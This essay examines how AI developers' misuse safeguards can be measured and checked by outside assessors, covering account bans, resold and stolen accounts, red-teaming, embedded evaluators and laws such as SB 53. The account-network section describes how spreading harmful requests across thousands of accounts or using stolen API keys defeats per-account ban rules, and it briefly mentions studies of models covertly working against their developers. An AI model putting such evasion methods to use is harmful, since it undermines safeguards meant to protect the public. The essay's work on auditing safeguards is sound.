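Clymer and colleagues propose a way to estimate, before release, how long it takes to get a new account. Their hypothetical developer requires users to prove their identity, for example through login.gov, the US government's sign-in service. The developer first suspends users who keep making suspicious requests, then warns them and finally bans them. A person reviews the worst cases and reports the user to the authorities.

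Banning red-teamers during the main evaluation would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more variable. So the developer lets them continue, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty to their score. The penalty still gives them a reason to avoid detection.

A different red team measures the size of the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks while the developer records how long this takes. The developer needs to run this evaluation only once for a given set of checks, and existing studies may already contain the answer. Testers can't legally use stolen identities or buy stolen accounts, so experts adjust the result for what a criminal could do.

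This adjustment could matter more than the measurement. If testers need 20 hours to pass the checks honestly but a criminal can buy an account in ten minutes, the result depends almost entirely on how well the experts know the account market. The experts could base their estimate on the prices and delivery times of accounts that investigators buy, with legal approval, and on how soon banned users return.

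Testers should also open several accounts in a row. Someone might need ten hours to learn how to pass the checks and open the first account, but only half an hour for each one after that. Twelve accounts would then take 15.5 hours, but a developer that timed only the first would estimate 120 hours. That overestimate would violate the safety case's requirement to estimate the delay from bans conservatively.

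The time penalty may understate the value of bans because it doesn't measure deterrence. A lone novice who loses an account and fears a visit from the police may abandon the project, even if opening a new account would take only ten minutes. But this fear probably has less effect on a professional reseller in another country.

### Resold, stolen and mass-produced accounts

The largest account networks that Anthropic describes belonged to companies that it accuses of copying Claude's abilities to train their own models.

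| Company | Fraudulent accounts | Traffic that Anthropic attributes to the company |
|---|---:|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools | Over 151 million exchanges, May–July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | Over 400,000 exchanges in 20 days |
| Zhipu | 273 | Over 3 million exchanges in ten days |

When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the other pool. The ban count would have risen by thousands with little effect on Alibaba's access. Yet the accounts in the table total only about 12,000, or roughly 0.1% of the bans in the first half of 2026, so the networks named in the report make up very little of the total.

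These campaigns weren't attempts to build weapons, but the proxy services behind them often serve many different customers. Their networks of accounts can also defeat safeguards that look for suspicious patterns in a single account. If someone sent 60 harmful requests at random through 5,380 accounts, there would be about a 72% chance that no account carried more than one. In that case, a rule that bans an account after five harmful answers would never affect this person. A relay that serves many customers through one account causes a different problem by mixing one person's requests with everybody else's.

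Anthropic says it tries to trace proxy accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time. The useful measure is then how long it takes to cut off the whole operation and how long the operation stays out. The company can also require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. This check is weaker than the universal identity check in the example safety case, because users who show no such signs may never have to verify their identity.

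Stolen access lets an attacker avoid sign-up checks. A single French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The attacker's software switched between keys and mixed its requests with the owners' normal traffic. By the time Anthropic disrupted the campaign, the attacker had broken into at least 14 of 42 targets, which included European political parties and media organisations. In another case, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks. Cancelling a stolen key stops the thief from using it but also interrupts the customer's work, and the thief may have other keys.

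Buying access is also risky for attackers. A group that advertised cheap Claude access secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic logins. A novice who bought from such a seller might get worse answers without knowing why. Investigators who estimate the time and money needed to get a new account should therefore include what buyers lose to fake offers, as they would with fake jailbreaks.

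Financial records suggest that people still get around the access controls on a large scale despite the bans. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* (2026) reports an estimate by the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, based on Anthropic's stock-market filing, that users who broke the access rules brought in $1.66–2.33 billion between January and September 2026, or 5–7% of the company's revenue. This covers resale and use from unsupported countries, most of which may be harmless apart from breaking those rules. Unlike a ban count, the estimate has a denominator, the company's total revenue.

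Anthropic told investors that finding and blocking violators takes time, and that it continues to receive payments from them until it does. It tightened its checks in August and September, and many users in Russia lost their accounts in October. The ban total for the second half of 2026 may therefore rise again even if no more people are misusing Claude than before.

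## Who outside the company can check the numbers?

Nearly every published figure on catch rates, repair times and bans comes from the company whose safeguards it describes. Outsiders can check such a figure by attacking the safeguards or by examining the evidence behind it. Some organisations grade only how much a company discloses, so their grades can't show whether a disclosed number is correct.

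### Who has tested, reviewed or graded

Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test safeguards directly under voluntary agreements with developers. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both had access to the company's systems at various stages of development. OpenAI reports that the two bodies jointly red-teamed its safeguards against biological misuse.

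The AI Security Institute publishes some results itself, including how many hours its experts needed to break different systems. According to CNAS, the institute also developed a new way to attack closed models, whose internal parameters attackers can't see, in February 2026. Outsiders can compare this work with what developers report about the same models.

Outsiders can't check CAISI's verdict on Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic announced the model's return in June 2026, it wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published its own statement. Anthropic's sentence leaves out how long the researchers tried, what they tried to obtain and how often they succeeded. "Extraordinarily strong" could mean stronger than other companies' safeguards or strong enough to stop a determined attacker.

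The verdict also covers two sets of safeguards, one that let Amazon's technique through and one that Anthropic built to block it. If both are extraordinarily strong, CAISI must have based its judgement mainly on something other than whether they blocked that technique, and readers can't tell what result would have led to a worse verdict. The government's decision to lift the export controls is some independent evidence that officials were satisfied, but the reason may have been that weaker models could do the same things, rather than that the safeguards had held up.

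Anthropic has since promised government testers early access to its most capable models, their safeguards, and the repairs it makes after significant jailbreaks. These pledges don't mention records of live traffic. CAISI may also have a smaller role in future testing. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes a June 2026 executive order that asks companies to give the government new models 30 days before release. The order divides testing among several agencies, including the National Security Agency, instead of giving CAISI the central role. Intelligence agencies publish little, so the public could learn less about the results.

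METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has mostly checked developers' evidence. For a 2025 pilot review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Its later *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. Neither review was about misuse safeguards, but the second shows that a reviewer with access to a company's private evidence can publicly disagree with the company.

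SecureBio has done the same kind of work on biological weapons. Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* lists SecureBio's review of the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. SecureBio calls the review the first of its kind. It also has a benchmark of hazardous and benign prompts, which makes it one of the few organisations that have both tested safeguards from outside and examined a developer's case for them.

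A reviewer who relies on a developer's report can miss risks that the report leaves out. The February report didn't treat the contractors' platforms as a risk, so even a reviewer who read the full unredacted text would have missed the gap in the biology classifiers, unless they had asked another source for a list of routes.

A group called MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's judgement that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached the company's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns help for expert researchers. It urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties and to commission independent risk assessments. The review covered the model's capabilities. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training, so the risk from novices depends heavily on the safeguards. Evidence about experts' work doesn't show how well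 those safeguards perform.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), grades companies on what they disclose. Under the scoring in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for example, a company earns one point by disclosing the name of its web crawler and how websites can opt out. If the index scored catch rates the same way, a developer that disclosed 50% would do as well as one that disclosed 95%. Such an index can still pressure companies to publish numbers, which others could then check.

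The Future of Life Institute (2025) relied on companies' own answers to a survey. It asked how long any outside evaluator had continuous access before release, and two of the answers were more than three weeks and more than two weeks. It also asked whether evaluators could publish without the company's approval. These answers help readers judge an outside test, but they describe its conditions, not its result.

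### What an assessor would need

An assessor who wanted to verify field metrics would need different records for each one.

| Metric | What the assessor needs | What a developer could otherwise get wrong or hide |
|---|---|---|
| Field recall | A definition of "harmful" fixed in advance, a random sample of logs, and the right to plant test requests unannounced | Misses that its own detectors can't see |
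| Coverage | A full list of access routes, with counts of answers and classifier decisions on each | A route that nobody remembered |
| Effort to break the safeguards | Hours worked by all participants, and every report with the reason for accepting or rejecting it | Successful attacks that it defined as allowed |
| Exposure window | Time-stamped records of each report, confirmation and repair, on every route | Days before the official clock started |
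| Effect of bans | Times of the first harmful request and the ban, and the number of harmful answers in between | Long delays behind a large total |

The definition of a harmful request has to come first because borderline cases can change the result a lot. Suppose reviewers judge 100 requests harmful and the safeguards caught 60 of them, but 30 of the 40 misses are borderline. If the developer looks at the misses and decides those 30 weren't harmful, recall rises from 60% to 86%. An assessor can prevent this by agreeing with the developer on written rules and worked examples before anyone sees the data.

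For the random sample, the developer could first give the assessor a numbered list of conversations without their text. The assessor would compare the length of the list with the conversation count from the servers that run the model, then pick numbers at random. The developer then couldn't remove an awkward conversation after learning which ones the assessor had picked.

Rechecking a small part of the developer's work, as financial auditors often do with a company's accounts, isn't enough here. Suppose the developer's staff read 10,000 conversations that the safeguards let through and found none harmful, and the assessor rereads 500 and agrees about all of them. By the rule of three, staff could still have mislabelled up to 60 of the 10,000 conversations, or 0.6%. If the safeguards let through 10 million conversations in total, 60,000 of them could be harmful. It is better for the assessor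 to mix known harmful conversations into the sample before the staff start reading. If the staff find 45 out of 50, they probably recognise between 78% and 97% of such cases.

Seeded test requests have to arrive unannounced because a developer that knew the date could make its classifiers stricter for a week, accepting extra false alarms that few companies would accept for a year. The assessor should choose the dates at random and deposit the list of requests with a third party before sending them, so that neither side can drop a result later. Somebody senior at the company, outside the team that runs the safeguards, has to know about the test, or the company might report the testers to the police.

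The usual arrangements for outside testing don't meet these conditions. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, eligible external evaluators use the company's API with zero data retention. This keeps their questions confidential, which matters if the questions contain hazardous information. But offline monitors can't analyse conversations that weren't stored, so these tests can't show whether those monitors would have caught an attacker.

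A list of access routes is most useful if the assessor builds it independently, from server records, invoices and contracts with resellers and contractors. Payments to outside vendors, for example, would have pointed to the contractors' platforms. The assessor could then send a few test requests through each route on the list.

Reports of jailbreaks are easier to audit because somebody outside the company usually has a copy. The assessor could draw 50 reports at random from HackerOne's records of Anthropic's bounties and look for each one in Anthropic's log. If the log were missing a tenth of the reports, there would be about a 0.5% chance of finding all 50 in it. If it were missing 2%, the chance would be 36%, so this check would detect careless or dishonest record-keeping but could easily miss occasional lost reports. Anthropic also takes reports by email, and the assessor would have to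 ask the senders about those.

The same seeded requests can help verify the ban records. An assessor whose test accounts send harmful requests knows exactly when each account sent its first one, how many answers it received and when it lost access. If the developer's log gives different times for these accounts, its figures for real users are probably wrong too.

### Privacy, hazards, secrets and dependence

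Privacy is a particular obstacle to the random sample. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. So even the outside assessor with the deepest access Anthropic has granted can't read the conversations needed to estimate field recall.

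One way around this is for the developer's staff to read the sample while the assessor chooses which conversations they get and adds the known harmful ones. The assessor would see labels and identifiers but no customer's text. The other checks hardly need customers' conversations. The seeded requests come from the assessor, counts of answers and classifier decisions contain no text, and repair dates can be checked without reading any conversations. Privacy is therefore a poor reason to leave coverage or repair times unverified, even though it is a good reason to keep real users' conversations inside the company.

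Fewer outside assessors can check safeguards on hazardous information, because judging whether an answer would help someone make a weapon takes expertise in the subject and secure handling of the answers. SecureBio and government laboratories have people who can do this. The results are much less sensitive than the answers. For example, knowing that the safeguards missed 14 of 400 requests gives an attacker almost no help. Results that reveal an unprotected route are an exception, and the developer should close the route before the assessor publishes anything.

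METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how far trade secrets can limit a report. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The agreement let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the full evidence could show other developers how to go faster.

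That argument is reasonable for research methods, but it hardly applies to most field metrics. A competitor learns nothing about training a model from knowing that a jailbreak stayed usable for nine days. The amount of traffic on each route may be commercially sensitive, but a developer can publish the share of traffic covered without the totals.

Dependence on the developer is harder to remedy, because the developer chooses its assessors and decides what they can see. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations. Anthropic now gives assessors one of three levels of access. Those at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those at the second can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.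 METR, at the third, has similar publication rights and employee-like access.

Even if the developer has the right to approve publication, an outside review can still be informative if the public knows it is under way. Suppose an assessor reaches a favourable conclusion 90% of the time when the safeguards work and 10% of the time when they don't, and the developer blocks every unfavourable report. A published report is nine times as likely if the safeguards work as if they don't, and the absence of one is nine times as likely if they don't. But if the developer secretly commissions five independent reviews and publishes only favourable ones, at least one will appear about 41% of the time even when the safeguards don't work. Seeing a published report is then only about 2.4 times as likely if the safeguards work. Developers should therefore announce each review when it starts, as Anthropic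 did with SecureBio's review of the chemical and biological chapter in its August report.

Money can influence assessors too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. A group of evaluators went further in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture, the consulting company Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work.

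METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, for documenting the conditions under which an evaluator worked. These measures help readers see when an assessor had too little access, though they don't increase that access.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

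In September 2026, Anthropic committed to placing independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same with "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a reason that applies directly to field metrics. Many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. Evaluators can't check those procedures by testing a finished model shortly before release.

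Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture first. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the work will include testing model safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. METR's employee-like access followed in October. METR's published assessment of AI research at Anthropic began earlier and was separate from the embedding programme.

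In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Their tasks differ from those at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Developer | Terms | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Risks, incidents and company practices |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Narrow access, approval needed to publish | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report |
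| Accenture | Anthropic | Early stage, paid by Anthropic | Evaluation and red-teaming of models, including tests of safeguards |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six staff for four months, two public reports | Whether models covertly work against their developers |
| METR | OpenAI | Agreed access to one large training run | Misaligned behaviour and the monitoring of it |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks, unpaid | Quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations |
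| Goodfire | OpenAI | Embedded researchers, mainly for OpenAI's own staff | Model internals during training |

Of OpenAI's four assessors, only SecureBio and Accenture have tasks that clearly include misuse safeguards. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its initial assessments concern models "during training and internal use". That makes sense after the summer's incidents with OpenAI's own agents, but it leaves out customers who try to misuse a released model. Perfect results from all four assessors would provide almost no evidence about the share of harmful requests that OpenAI's classifiers catch.

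OpenAI's terms are also narrower than Altman's promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves which of its staff take part and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will report which requests OpenAI declined. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will get the unredacted findings.

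Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's similar right to explain the limits of its work in public. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. These limits would matter for misuse metrics too, because an engineer who maintains a contractors' platform may know that a classifier is switched off there while the people who write the risk report don't. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment, that assessors can ask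 to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it falls short of the pledge. That judgement seems fair. Several assessors have negotiated good terms for disclosing what they couldn't see, which makes their reports easier to interpret. None of the announced terms at either company gives assessors the right to plant test requests in live traffic or to sample customers' conversations.

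### What laws and pledges require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring field data. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to monitor their most capable models after release. The methods it suggests include bug bounties, privacy-preserving analysis of logs, and collecting information about breaches of usage rules. Signatories also describe their safeguards, including the limitations, to the EU's AI Office. But the code doesn't set a minimum catch rate or a maximum repair time, and it doesn't require developers to publish their results on either measure.

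California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and third parties' role in them. Developers must therefore describe their safeguards, but the law does not require them to publish any field metrics. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that publishes a catch rate has a legal reason to make sure it is accurate.

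SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. It defines these incidents largely by actual harm, or by a model deceiving its developer in a dangerous way. An eleven-month gap in biology classifiers, with no known harm, would probably not qualify. Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act requires a published safety framework and incident reports, which are due within 72 hours, but no field metric.

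Companies meet such requirements with documents about their procedures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its framework under California's SB 53 and is also meant to meet the European code. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the Californian law. These documents let outsiders check whether a company has promised a safeguard, but outsiders would need operating records to find out how well it works.

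Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. How much these could reveal about misuse safeguards depends on how specific the company's framework is. If the company writes only that it "uses classifiers to reduce misuse", an auditor can only confirm that classifiers exist. The auditor can count exceptions if the company writes that the classifiers run on every route and that it repairs serious jailbreaks within ten days. A developer that expects an audit therefore has some reason to prefer vague wording. This is an argument for specifying the metrics in the law or an auditing standard.

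The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, describes it as an agreement to independent assessments of its safety controls. Neither description mentions a catch rate, a coverage figure or a repair time. OpenAI says its November assessments support this commitment, although they deal with training and internal use. So a company can apparently claim to honour the accord without letting anyone check any of its misuse metrics.
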